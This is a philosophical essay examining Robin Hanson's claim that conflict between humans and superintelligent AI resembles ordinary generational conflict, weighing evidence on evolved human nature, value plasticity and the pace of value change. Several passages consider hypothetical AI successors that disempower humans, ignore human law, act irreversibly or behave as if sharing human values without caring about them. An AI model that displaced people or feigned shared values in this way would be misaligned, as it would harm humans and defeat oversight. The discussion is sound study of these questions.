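# Are AI Successors Like Children? Generational Value Change and the Values of Superintelligent AI

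## Hanson's claim that conflict with AI is ordinary generational conflict

Human generations have so far handed the world over to their children and grandchildren, who usually keep some of what their elders cared about and drop the rest. A successor, in the broad sense, is any agent, biological or not, that comes after present humans and takes over many of the decisions they now make. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems would therefore also be successors if they came to run firms, armies, laboratories and governments.

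In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a short commentary on the philosopher David Chalmers's article *The Singularity* (2010), the economist Robin Hanson compares conflict between humans and superintelligent machines to ordinary conflict between generations. He argues that people who expect trouble with such machines are expecting a very old kind of trouble, in which older generations dislike what younger ones believe and fear being neglected by them. Chalmers replied that the machines would be too powerful for the comparison to hold.

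The exchange belongs to a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Its guest editor, Uziel Awret, recalls in his *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers agreed on the project at the end of a 2010 conference in Tucson. More than twenty commentaries followed, filling two issues. Many commentators disputed whether machines could become so intelligent, or whether a computer copy of a brain would be conscious. Hanson instead granted most of Chalmers's predictions and asked what was new in them.

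### Chalmers' two worries

Chalmers defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, as artificial intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a war or a deliberate ban, that would stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. The last step rests on a point that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, leading to an intelligence explosion.

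Chalmers thinks that what happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what the AI++ values. He uses "values" broadly, to cover goals, desires and preferences. An agent wants some things for their own sake (final values) and others for what they bring (instrumental values). A man who wants money so that he can feed his children holds money as an instrumental value and, presumably, his children's welfare as a final one. Chalmers draws a similar line between basic and nonbasic values. A computer emulation of someone's brain might keep that person's basic value of self-preservation but come to care more about emulations than other people do, because its circumstances have changed. So two generations can disagree about many particular things while sharing the same final values.

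Chalmers's first worry is how AI successors would treat humans. They might compete with humans for things that both want, and systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction would not be especially likely to defer to another species. Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in such a world: extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration. He prefers integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains or moving their minds onto computers.

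The second worry is about what successors would do with the world, which could go badly even if nobody builds a hostile machine. Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful AI+ valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Good values at the start would not guarantee a good outcome either. In a crisis, for example, a well-meaning system might have to create a more powerful successor with no time to get the successor's values right.

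Either of these worries could come true without the other. Successors could take great care of everyone now alive and then spend later centuries on something those people would have found worthless. They could also fully share human ideals and still push the actual humans aside.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson thinks the prediction of AI++ does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The number of human foragers doubled roughly every hundred thousand years and the number of farmers roughly every thousand, while over the last century the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. If a new era sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy might double every few months or less, and if eras contain comparable numbers of doublings, that era should start within a century or so. He also prefers to measure the capacity of a whole civilisation. For many mental tasks, he writes, present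 civilisation is already as far beyond the people of a hundred thousand years ago as they were beyond a mouse. On this measure, AI++ would continue the growth in capacity that has occurred throughout human history.

One could fairly object that this changes the subject, because everyone in a civilisation shares in its capacity to some extent, whereas Chalmers worries about some agents having capacity that others lack. Hanson addresses this next. He argues that unless everyone and everything in the future is equally superintelligent, newer "generations" will have more capacity than older ones, so the question becomes how generations get along.

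Hanson's talk of generations relies on a loose notion of descent, as he openly acknowledges. He defines descendants as things that originate from present people and whose form and details come from those people and echo them. The definition doesn't depend on biology, so it covers AI systems designed by human engineers, biological great-grandchildren, and any mixture of the two. It might even cover a legal code or a company. This breadth isn't a fault, but it means that AI systems count as descendants by stipulation. Whether they resemble children in the ways that make family life tolerable remains open, and how much they inherit from the people who make them is an empirical question.

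Hanson then describes two conflicts that he regards as standard. The first is over resources, between generations alive at the same time. Human children begin with very little capacity and are at the mercy of their elders. Later the positions reverse, because the old, who usually had less capacity than the young to begin with, lose more of it as they near death. The young can then treat the old with less deference than the old would like, and in the extreme case might exterminate them. Hanson credits natural selection and market economies with preventing this. Natural selection gave humans enough feeling for infants and elderly kin to keep the species going, though people in severe shortage have killed both. Market economies let people save in their strong middle years for their weak later ones. In rich countries, unrelated people usually keep the promises made to the retired, although crime,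 fraud, taxation and hyperinflation sometimes reduce the sums.

The other conflict concerns how later generations behave. Older people want younger ones to remember them and to stay loyal to their clan, religion, nation or moral norms. Younger people's behaviour changes anyway, through random drift or adaptation to new circumstances, and Hanson thinks most people's ancestors of a few centuries ago would dislike many of the results. While both generations are alive, they can bargain over behaviour as they do over resources. After the older generation dies, it has fewer ways to influence the younger one. Indoctrination can wear off quickly. Bequests with conditions attached ought to work better, because a sum earning 3 percent interest a year grows about 370-fold in two centuries. But few such conditions are legally enforceable, because of a distaste for "dead hands" controlling the living.

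Hanson matches each of Chalmers' worries to one of these two conflicts. He sees the fear that AI+ systems will not treat humans well as an older generation's fear about its treatment during the overlap. He likewise reads Chalmers' preference for integration as an older generation's wish to be the most capable generation present, and so avoid both the retirement community and life among more capable juniors. He sees the fear that AI+ systems will act on the wrong values as older generations' familiar wish for loyalty. Hanson objects that Chalmers gives no reason why these conflicts would be interestingly different when one party is superintelligent, though he does not call either fear foolish.

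If conflict with AI is ordinary generational conflict, existing remedies may work. Hanson proposes strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations would use retirement contracts to save directly for their later years, and bequest contracts to pay younger generations to preserve particular loyalties. He argues that more capable descendants would honour these contracts because much of their own social order would depend on contract law, and breaking it in one place might weaken it elsewhere. *Chalmers Reply #2*, his blog post about the paper, repeats related advice he gave in April 2010, which was to put less emphasis on the line between "them" and "us" and to use the same institutions to keep the peace within each group and between the two. An AI system that relies on courts to settle disputes with other AI systems has some reason not to undermine those courts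 in disputes with humans.

Hanson offers this proposal as easier and safer than an ideal that Chalmers mentions, in which designers can prove that their AI systems and all successor systems will always have benign values. He thinks even attempting such a proof would require very strict control and regimentation. He concedes that contracts would not work in every scenario, and Chalmers had already doubted, in a footnote, that much more powerful systems would bother with human law. Pensions have a long and fairly good record, but by Hanson's own account the law mostly does not enforce conditional bequests. His appeal to "many successful historical analogies" therefore supports pensions, his remedy for Chalmers' first worry, much better than conditional bequests, his remedy for the second.

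Hanson allows that the nature of generational conflict might change in the future. He suggests that longer lives or faster growth could increase the number of generations alive at one time and how much they differ in peak capacity. People might copy minds directly instead of raising each one from infancy, which would probably keep the copies' values closer to the originals'. Encoding values explicitly and transparently might make indoctrination easier and more reliable. The last two changes would help an older generation that wanted its values to survive. Only the first seems bad for it, and Hanson presents that change as an increase in something that already exists.

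### What the comparison needs in order to work

Hanson argues from analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument compares a familiar source with a target that people want to learn about. If the two are alike in certain known respects and the source has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. His argument is not absurd, but it is very weak, because the likenesses he listed have little to do with what makes a planet habitable.

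Counting resemblances therefore shows little, because the argument depends on whether the further feature results, in the source, from things the target shares. The philosopher Mary Hesse called the likenesses between the two cases horizontal relations and the connections within each case vertical ones. Hanson's source is the succession of human generations, and his target is the succession from humans to AI. In both cases the newcomers come from their elders, overlap with them, outgrow them and want somewhat different things, so the horizontal relations are real enough. The further feature is that people have managed to live with the conflict. If they have managed because of contracts and courts, that may carry over to AI. But if the reason is that parents and children feel for one another, or that neither side could easily crush the other, it carries over only if those conditions do.

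Hanson draws two conclusions. The first is that human–AI conflict falls under the same general headings as generational conflict. This is a modest claim, and the mapping makes a decent case for it. The second is that familiar remedies will keep the conflict within bounds, which is a much stronger claim and needs more support.

AI systems will differ from children in some ways, and it matters whether a given difference is one of degree or of kind. In *Intellect*, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) says that two things differ in degree when one has more of a property that both have, and in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. A cool bath and a hot bath differ in degree, while ice differs from both in kind because it is solid. But the difference between ice and liquid water results from a difference of degree in the motion of their molecules, so Adler calls it a superficial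 difference in kind. He calls a difference in kind "radical" only when it has no such explanation.

Adler drew this distinction between differences of degree and of kind in a 1967 book. Economos (1968) soon found it hard to define precisely in a RAND Corporation paper, *Identity and "The Difference"*. She agreed that a quantity can cross a critical threshold and so produce a difference in kind. But she pointed out that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and that every object differs in kind from every other if exact position counts as a property. The distinction therefore needs a limit on which properties matter. For AI successors, the analogy with human generations supplies one. A difference is of degree if it is more or less of something that already varies between human generations, and of kind if it removes a condition on which the analogy depends. So "humans have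 always had some of that" is not a complete answer to a claimed difference, because a large enough change in quantity can still remove such a condition, as cooling eventually turns water to ice.

### Two ways of defending the comparison

Hanson later accused people who fear AI of "othering" it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who agrees with parts of this charge and criticizes others, has reconstructed the argument behind it. On his reconstruction, people worried about AI are much more afraid of future AIs than of future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and also more likely to have values whose pursuit would leave the future with almost no value. Hanson denies both claims. If he is right, the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

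Hanson's argument depends on this denial, and Carlsmith finds two defences of it in his work. One is that AIs will be more like present humans than people worried about AI expect. Hanson predicts that firms will design and select AI systems to fit into roles that humans have shaped, so the systems will think and act roughly as humans do, and the same laws and social pressures will restrain them. Carlsmith considers this under-argued. A system can fit into the human economy without having values that resemble human ones in the relevant way, and it isn't obvious that laws protecting humans would still bind AIs that held most of the hard power.

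The other defence is that future humans will be less like present ones than people who worry about AI assume. Human values have changed enormously, and Hanson thinks this happened mainly through competition, contingency, and economic and technological change, with rational reflection playing little part. This is value drift, meaning change that comes from chance, selection or circumstance rather than from reasons that people with the earlier values would accept. After another ten generations of drift, humans too might want things that people today would find appalling. Carlsmith finds this the more interesting defence, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the present if they could think it over properly.

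Hanson's argument is also a limited defence of AI. If human descendants will have alien values anyway, then alien values are not a particular reason to object to AI, but this makes the human alternative worse without making the AI future any better. Value drift bears only on how good the future will be. It does not reassure someone who fears being killed by AI, because human descendants do not usually kill older generations, however much their values have changed.

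Critics of the comparison cite four differences between AI systems and children. AI systems lack the evolved human nature that children share with their parents. Their values might depart from their makers' values all at once, whereas human values change slowly from one generation to the next. They could have almost any final goal, however intelligent they became, a claim philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. Their power over humans could also far exceed any that a younger generation has held over an older one, the difference Chalmers emphasized in his reply.

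## The evolved human nature that children share

A newborn child has none of its parents' opinions, but its brain grows from nearly the same genes as theirs. Parents who want to raise a decent person therefore start with a good deal already in place. Critics of Hanson's comparison think that people who build AI systems start with nothing of the kind. Their argument runs as follows:

- Children inherit drives, and dispositions to learn, that are common to the whole species.
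- These drives and dispositions limit which values an upbringing can produce.
- An AI system does not inherit them.
- So the values of an AI system are not limited in that way.

The conclusion doesn't rule out other limits. For example, training might keep an AI system's values close to human ones even though biology doesn't, but that would need separate evidence.

Human nature could limit people's values strictly or loosely. A strict limit would make certain values impossible for any human being, however their parents raised them, while a loose one would make those values rare, hard to teach, or quick to fade once the teaching stopped. The evidence for loose limits is much stronger, and they may always have been enough for family life.

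### Why people have nearly the same mental machinery

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that all humans have nearly the same brain design, apart from some possible differences between the sexes. His argument concerns complex adaptations, traits that need many genes working together. Suppose gene B is useful only to an animal that also has gene A. While A is rare, most carriers of B gain nothing from it, so natural selection hardly favours B. A has to become nearly universal before B can spread, and both have to be common before a gene that depends on them can spread.

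He considers six interdependent genes, each present in a tenth of the population. The chance that one animal has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and that animal would pass on only about half of them to each of its young. So by the time an adaptation has become complex, every member of the species has some version of it, just as birds with smoother or rougher feathers all have wings.

Yudkowsky expects all humans to have the same emotions because emotions depend on complex brain wiring. He cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, traits so common that anthropologists hardly bother to report them, and says that six basic emotions go with the same facial expressions in every known culture. Psychologists dispute how uniform these expressions are, but the argument about genes doesn't depend on them.

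Commenters on the post found problems with the genetic argument. One pointed out that if B does no harm on its own, it can spread even when only a fifth of the population has A, though selection for B is then five times weaker. Natural selection can also preserve several variants of a gene indefinitely if each is most useful when rare, as with some disease-resistance genes. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) reports a further challenge from Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They grant that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the last 50,000 years or so, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

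These corrections are fair, and people may well differ in temperament more than Yudkowsky allows. But the corrections do little to support Hanson's argument, which requires the gap between a parent and an AI system to resemble the gap between a parent and a child. Parents and children don't differ in whether they have emotions at all.

Another commenter raised a problem that matters more for the comparison with generations. People may be alike compared with other possible minds, but they vary enormously by their own standards, and what they all share can't settle their moral disagreements. No human could hold a moral view that was truly contrary to human nature, so every view of the young that has ever appalled the old was consistent with human nature. Psychological unity therefore never guaranteed that parents would like their children's values, and at most it kept out values that no human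 generation has yet had to live with.

### Raising an AI in a loving family

When people first hear that AI might turn out hostile, they often suggest raising it with kindness. Yudkowsky responded to this suggestion in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), named after an old science-fiction plot. A crew captures an alien ship that can dematerialise, pries a control lever off its bridge and takes it back to their own ship, which can then dematerialise too. The plot is silly because the lever does nothing without the machinery behind it.

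Kindness affects how children turn out because something in their brains responds to it. Parents credit the kindness because they can see it and it varies from one home to another. Nobody sees the mechanism in the brain, and families don't differ in it because every child has it.

Yudkowsky adds that an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and link that sense to its fur. An onlooker might still attribute the coat to the cold alone. Similarly, a child who responds to kindness with kindness has inherited something more elaborate than a fixed tendency to be kind. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of partial languages end up speaking a creole with a grammar of its own, so they don't simply copy their surroundings.

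He concludes that an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that after a loving childhood, because nothing in it would turn affection into concern for the people who gave it. He also thinks a machine that is kind however people treat it would be easier to design than one that becomes kind when people treat it well. So anyone who can't yet build the easier one can't rely on upbringing either.

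Parts of this argument are out of date. Yudkowsky asks whether programmers would write the code for a sullen teenager line by line, but developers now write very little of an AI system's behaviour that way. They train the system, and training produces plenty of behaviour that nobody wrote in, so the absence of code for resentment or gratitude doesn't prove that a trained system lacks either. The main point still holds, because training has to supply whatever makes a system respond to kindness, and kind treatment alone doesn't supply it. His evidence from humans is weaker. He says that Soviet indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers because no known childhood can produce selfless humans. But Soviet citizens had other reasons to look after themselves, including shortages, and one failed programme is poor evidence about what every possible upbringing could achieve.

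Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed the argument into a theory of the brain. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with random settings and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that genes specify. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes innate drives, which are circuits in the Steering Subsystem that send reward signals, from desires, which people learn. For example, someone might learn to desire world peace because the thought of other people being happy has repeatedly triggered a reward.

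Byrnes suggests that a single brain circuit underlies much of social life. Its effects depend on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and whether they believe the other person is thinking about them. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to see friends happy and unpleasant to see them suffer, while "Approval Reward" makes people want their friends to like and admire them. With enemies, the same circuit makes people enjoy seeing them suffer and want to pick fights with them. On this account, a child who gives away a toy and sees a happy friend and a proud parent gets both rewards, and comes to want to do such things again. The proposal is fairly specific about the mechanism, but Byrnes describes the neuron groups involved as hypothesised and calls the preprint a sketch.

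Byrnes applies it to AI in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, which he revised in January 2026. By "brain-like" AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means a hypothetical design that learns the way brains do, including after its release. He thinks appropriate social instincts and appropriate life experience would together produce a well-meaning AGI, but that neither is enough by itself. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with love and firm boundaries, and the animals have often ended up seriously injuring someone. Wolves and chimpanzees have rich social instincts of their own, so they are a better example than Yudkowsky's paperclip machine of why social drives have to be roughly the right ones.

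In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes observes that some innate drives, such as curiosity, may be essential for general intelligence, while others, such as the drive to be kind to friends, are part of human nature but not essential for intelligence. A firm that only wanted a capable system would have a reason to include curiosity but no comparable reason to include kindness. Programmers could also add drives that no animal has ever had, such as one for predicting share prices correctly. Byrnes therefore expects AI to have radically non-human motives unless people work to prevent them.

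He thinks a loving family would probably work for an AGI that already had human-like social instincts, but doubts it would be practical. Silicon chips switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers wasted most of that speed, an AGI might think a thousand times faster than a person and get through twenty years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with human parents would take up most of the training time, and developers who skipped the conversations would have a large competitive advantage.

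Byrnes's account of what happens after childhood bears directly on Hanson's comparison. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives under their supervision, but the child then grows up, moves to a distant city, and over time settles into whatever beliefs and habits suit them. Byrnes argues that an AGI that kept learning would do the same, so in the long run its innate drives and environment would matter more than the childhood its programmers gave it. He acknowledges, however, that people from very different cultures do end up with different ideas of a good life, and that an AGI might do something irreversible before the effects of its upbringing wore off. Human parents also lose control of how their children turn out, but those children still have human drives as adults.

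A lack of human drives could also make AI safer. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that natural selection gave organisms drives that language models lack. But because these models don't have to keep themselves alive, he thinks they have no motive of their own to dominate people or compete with them for resources. He also thinks they absorb human values from the text they learn from. He is right that evolution left humans with rivalry as well as kindness, and Hanson's account of generational conflict includes young people who want what their elders have. But his argument is reassuring only if AI systems continue to have no lasting goals of their own. A system that acquired such goals in training could harm people without spite, because nothing made it care about them.

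### What surveys, ethnographies and twins show about limits

If a common nature limits human values, people in very different societies should agree about values more than one would expect by chance. Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) found such agreement in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*. They compared how people in 13 nations rated the importance of ten types of value as guiding principles in their lives, using representative or nearly representative samples. They checked the results against schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. Benevolence (concern for people one deals with often), self-direction and universalism consistently ranked as most important, and power, tradition and stimulation as least important. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking correlated at least 0.80 with the ranking across all nations.

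This agreement is striking, but its source is unclear. The respondents all lived in the late twentieth century, and many were teachers or students, who have a good deal in common wherever they live. They also reported their own values, and people who rate benevolence highly may not act on it. Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ranking largely by what societies need to function. If they are right, some of the limit comes from living in a society, and AI systems that depended on cooperation as much as humans do might face it too, which would support Hanson's argument.

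In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a display of dominance.

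The study found that where the records mention these behaviours, they almost always describe people as approving of them, though it didn't find all seven rules in every society. This leaves open how much weight each society gives a rule, what happens when two rules conflict, and above all who counts as a member of the group. The predictions come from game theory, the mathematical study of how agents should act when each one's outcome depends on what the others do, and that reasoning doesn't require human genes. Any agents that kept needing one another's help might arrive at similar rules, and might stop applying them to anyone whose help they no longer needed.

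Researchers use twins to study why people within a population differ. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. The "ACE" model divides the variation in an attitude into A, the share that comes from genes, C, the share that comes from surroundings the twins have in common, and E, the rest, including measurement error. In the simplest version of the model, the correlation between identical twins is A + C and the correlation between fraternal twins is ½A + C. The difference is ½A, so doubling it gives A, the heritability. Byrnes's *Heritability* (2025) discusses the limitations of this simplest version.

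In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005), John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this method to American twins who had given their views on 28 political topics, such as school prayer and property taxes. They attributed about 43 percent of the variation in an overall index of conservatism to genes, 22 percent to shared surroundings and 35 percent to everything else. Upbringing mattered more for which party people identified with.

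These figures are evidence against the idea that upbringing alone determines political attitudes, but they provide little evidence about the limits of human values. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, stresses that heritability is a ratio of variances in a particular population, so it depends on the time and place. It can be close to zero even for a trait that genes produce. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most people who have fewer lost one through accident or illness, so the number of legs has a low heritability. A twin study would also fail to detect a capacity for sympathy that everyone shared, though that capacity could still be the reason upbringing works.

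The estimates are also open to dispute. Sasha Gusev, a prominent critic of twin studies, points out in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that twin models count certain interactions between genes and shared surroundings as heritability. For example, if some children respond more strongly to a religious home because of their genes, the model attributes to genes an effect that also depended on the home.

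### How plastic human values are

Hanson thinks humans can acquire such a wide range of values that biology offers little protection. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to him that AI could have any values at all while humans could not, possibly because humans are a particular kind of biological creature. Hanson replied that people are highly plastic and that this is the main lesson of anthropology. This account comes from *Tales from the Drift Wars* by the game designer Frank Lantz, who warns that he edited, compressed and paraphrased the conversation.

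Anthropology shows that human values can vary widely, but it can't show that they can vary without limit, because every society anthropologists have studied consisted of humans. Human diets range from almost entirely meat to no meat at all, but that doesn't mean people could live on wood. However, the fact that no known society has held a certain value doesn't prove that no society could.

Grace also proposed that core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less than instrumental ones. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now. More generally, he sees no principle for deciding how broadly to define the value that should last. Someone might accept losing a song as long as people still liked hip hop, losing hip hop as long as people still liked music, or even losing music as long as people enjoyed something equally difficult and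 expressive. Claims about human universals face the same difficulty. Societies look very similar if one asks whether people return favours, but much less similar if one asks which favours they owe and to whom.

Hanson then argues that AI systems will probably acquire human values in much the way children do. People put the young in situations where they must act as if they shared their elders' values, and eventually they do. He expects firms to put AI systems under similar pressure, with similar results. Yudkowsky and Byrnes would reply that this is the detached lever fallacy. The pressure changes children partly because they want the approval of the people around them. A system without that want might learn to act as if it shared the values without ever coming to care about them. Hanson may still be right about AI training, but the success of schools isn't much evidence for it.

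AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope challenge the argument differently, by asking how genes could give anyone values. Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) starts from artificial neural networks. It seems hard to scan a trained network and find where it represents the idea of a tree, because that idea forms during training in an unpredictable place. The idea of death presumably forms in a similarly unpredictable place in a child's brain, so genes can't simply connect that place to fear. Turner infers that there are many values and biases that genes cannot hardcode.

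Turner and Pope's alternative is shard theory, which holds that human values are collections of lasting tendencies called "shards". *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of making a friend smile. When someone sees their friend smile, their brain's reward centre responds, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After enough such episodes, the person has a shard that influences their decisions in similar situations.

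If Turner and Pope's shard theory is right, people learn most of their values rather than inheriting a list of things to care about. But their own example depends on a reward centre that responds to a friend's smile, which the child didn't have to learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly argues that evolution gave humans many intermediate rewards, including some for social bonding, and a tendency to attend to faces and voices. The critics' argument was about drives and dispositions to learn, so it is compatible with most of what shard theory claims.

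At the end of the version on his own site, TurnTrout, Turner acknowledges that his argument leaves open why people "almost always care about other people" if genes can't even build circuits that reward thoughts about people. Byrnes has a possible answer, which he illustrates with spiders. Genes can build a crude detector for a large spider in view, but not one for the belief that a spider is somewhere nearby. But if the brain learns to predict when the crude detector will respond, and the prediction itself triggers an unpleasant signal, then the thought of an unseen spider becomes unpleasant too. A crude response to a friend who is present could extend in the same way to a friend who is far away, without the genes having to locate the idea of a friend in the brain.

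This gives Hanson's view some support. If people learn complicated values from crude rewards, a machine might learn similar values from suitable rewards and experience, without anyone having to write out human morality in full. Someone would still have to find suitable rewards for the machine, whereas children inherit theirs.

### Slavery and human sacrifice

Many societies accepted slavery, and some, including the Aztecs, sacrificed people to their gods. The people who did these things had the same evolved nature as people who now find them appalling. Evolved nature therefore doesn't rule out either practice, and any version of the argument that assumes it does is false. Hanson is right about how plastic human values are, and his opponents shouldn't suggest that human descendants would be safe simply because they were human.

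But the practices are less alien than they first appear. Aztec priests believed that the gods needed blood to keep the sun moving. Someone who believed this could favour sacrifice out of concern for everyone's survival, a concern people today share. Much of the disagreement would then be about facts. In another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes much ancient worship as a practical transaction, which worshippers would give up if they learned that it brought them nothing. He also thinks that most people of the past would, on reflection, endorse the rejection of slavery, which may well be true but can't be tested.

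Slavery is harder to explain as a factual mistake, because slaveholders could see that slaves suffered. Byrnes uses indifference to slaves as an example of how Sympathy Reward can fail. People may not think about the sufferer, or may see them as less than a person, an enemy, unimportant, or better off than they really are. Because witnessing suffering is unpleasant, people have a motive to adopt one of these attitudes when helping would require a sacrifice. Slaveholders did describe slaves as captured enemies, as lesser beings, or as fortunate to have a master. Someone who felt no sympathy would have had less need of such excuses. This explanation calls for a little caution, since a theory that accounts for both compassion and cruelty is hard to refute with examples of either.

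Shard theory can explain why a child in a slaveholding family grows up to accept slavery. The child's comfort and the family's approval both reward acceptance, and the suffering of slaves seldom harms the child. The theory less easily explains why the same child also grows up to love friends and relatives, as people in nearly every society do, unless inherited rewards are a large part of the cause.

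The cooperative rules that Curry and his colleagues found don't rule out slavery either. A slaveholder can help his kin, return favours, fight bravely, respect his neighbour's property, including slaves, and expect deference from those below him. The rules don't specify whom they protect. Slaves and sacrificial victims were often captives or foreigners, and their masters had never depended on them as a child depends on a parent.

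People usually keep feeling sympathy for their elderly parents. As children they spent years needing their parents and wanting their approval, and inherited drives turned that experience into an attachment that tends to last even when they reject their parents' religion or politics. Hanson's comparison depends on this attachment, so an AI successor without these drives or a substitute for them would differ in kind from a child. Copying human social instincts into an AI would only partly solve the problem, because the copy would include the ways people stop feeling sympathy, and a much more capable successor might find it easy to see humans as unimportant.

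## How far and how fast values change between human generations

Children who share their parents' evolved nature can still reject much of what their parents believe. Whether this should worry an older generation depends on what one measures, and debates about AI successors often mix up three measures:

- distance, or how much a later generation's values differ from an earlier one's
- speed, or how much values change in a given time, such as one lifetime
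- reflective endorsement, or whether the earlier generation would approve of the change after learning the relevant facts and thinking it through

Small changes in values between generations can add up to a large change, even if each one gives parents little to object to. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 99 percent of its parents' values. Roughly a hundred generations separate Plato from people today, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so people today would share a little over a third of Plato's values.

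The figure of 1 percent a generation comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in another conversation with Hanson that Lantz paraphrases. Aaronson thinks people can accept gradual change even if it eventually leads somewhere very different. An abrupt takeover would worry him much more, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them. Hanson replied that other people tell him they care only about where the changes eventually lead, not how fast they happen. He suspects that a rapid intelligence explosion frightens these people mainly because it brings a distant future closer.

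If Aaronson is right, slower AI development would remove much of the problem, and very fast change among humans would be a problem too. But slowing down does little for someone who objects to the values that result, unless the extra time changes those values.

### Why Hanson expects more conflict as growth speeds up

Hanson made his argument about speed in a short reply to the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* warned that machines might surpass humans in science, manufacturing and strategy, and then destroy what humans value as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Hanson's reply appeared in the 2013 anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*, and an admirer of it later reposted the full text as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*. Hanson claims that these concerns depend very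 little on whether humanity's descendants are artificial, or even on how intelligent they are. They follow from three long-run trends:

- Human capacity has kept growing. For a long time this allowed more people to live, and lately it has also raised incomes.
- The growth has itself sped up, in jumps that came with the first humans, then farming, then industry.
- Values have changed as well, and they changed faster when capacity changed faster. Genes carried many of the earlier changes, and culture carries most of them today.

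Lifespans have meanwhile stayed the same or grown longer, so a single lifetime contains more change than it used to. Older people therefore share the world with younger people who are more powerful than they are and who disagree with them about more things than before. To show that this has little to do with AI, Hanson takes a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon worry about machines and replaces their words for machines with "descendants", and the passage still makes sense.

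The substitution is clever, but it only shows that the worry can be stated without mentioning AI. The person who reposted the reply objected that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus humanity's child, and nobody would conclude that people should treat it like one. A reader added that human generations have disagreed about which god to believe in or when to kill an enemy, but a wish to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware would break sharply with that whole range of values. This objection is about how far values could change, which Hanson's three trends don't limit. The trends concern speed, and may explain why people now live to see more change than their ancestors did.

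### How much growth fits into one lifetime

The table below uses Hanson's doubling times for the world economy to count the doublings in an adult life of 50 years. For the new era he thinks possible, it uses a doubling time of three months.

| Economy | Time to double | Doublings in 50 years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1,000 years | 0.05 | 3.5 percent |
| Industry | 15 years | 3.3 | about tenfold |
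| Hypothetical new era | 3 months | 200 | about 10⁶⁰-fold |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so growth at the rate in the last row would almost certainly have to stop long before the 50 years were up. But an economy that doubled every three months would double 3.3 times in ten months, which is as much growth as people now see in an adult lifetime. The same growth would have taken more than 3,000 years in the farming era.

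If values changed in proportion to growth, those ten months would also bring a lifetime's worth of value change. Hanson asserts a link of this kind in his reply but doesn't measure it, and there are good reasons to doubt that values follow growth at all closely.

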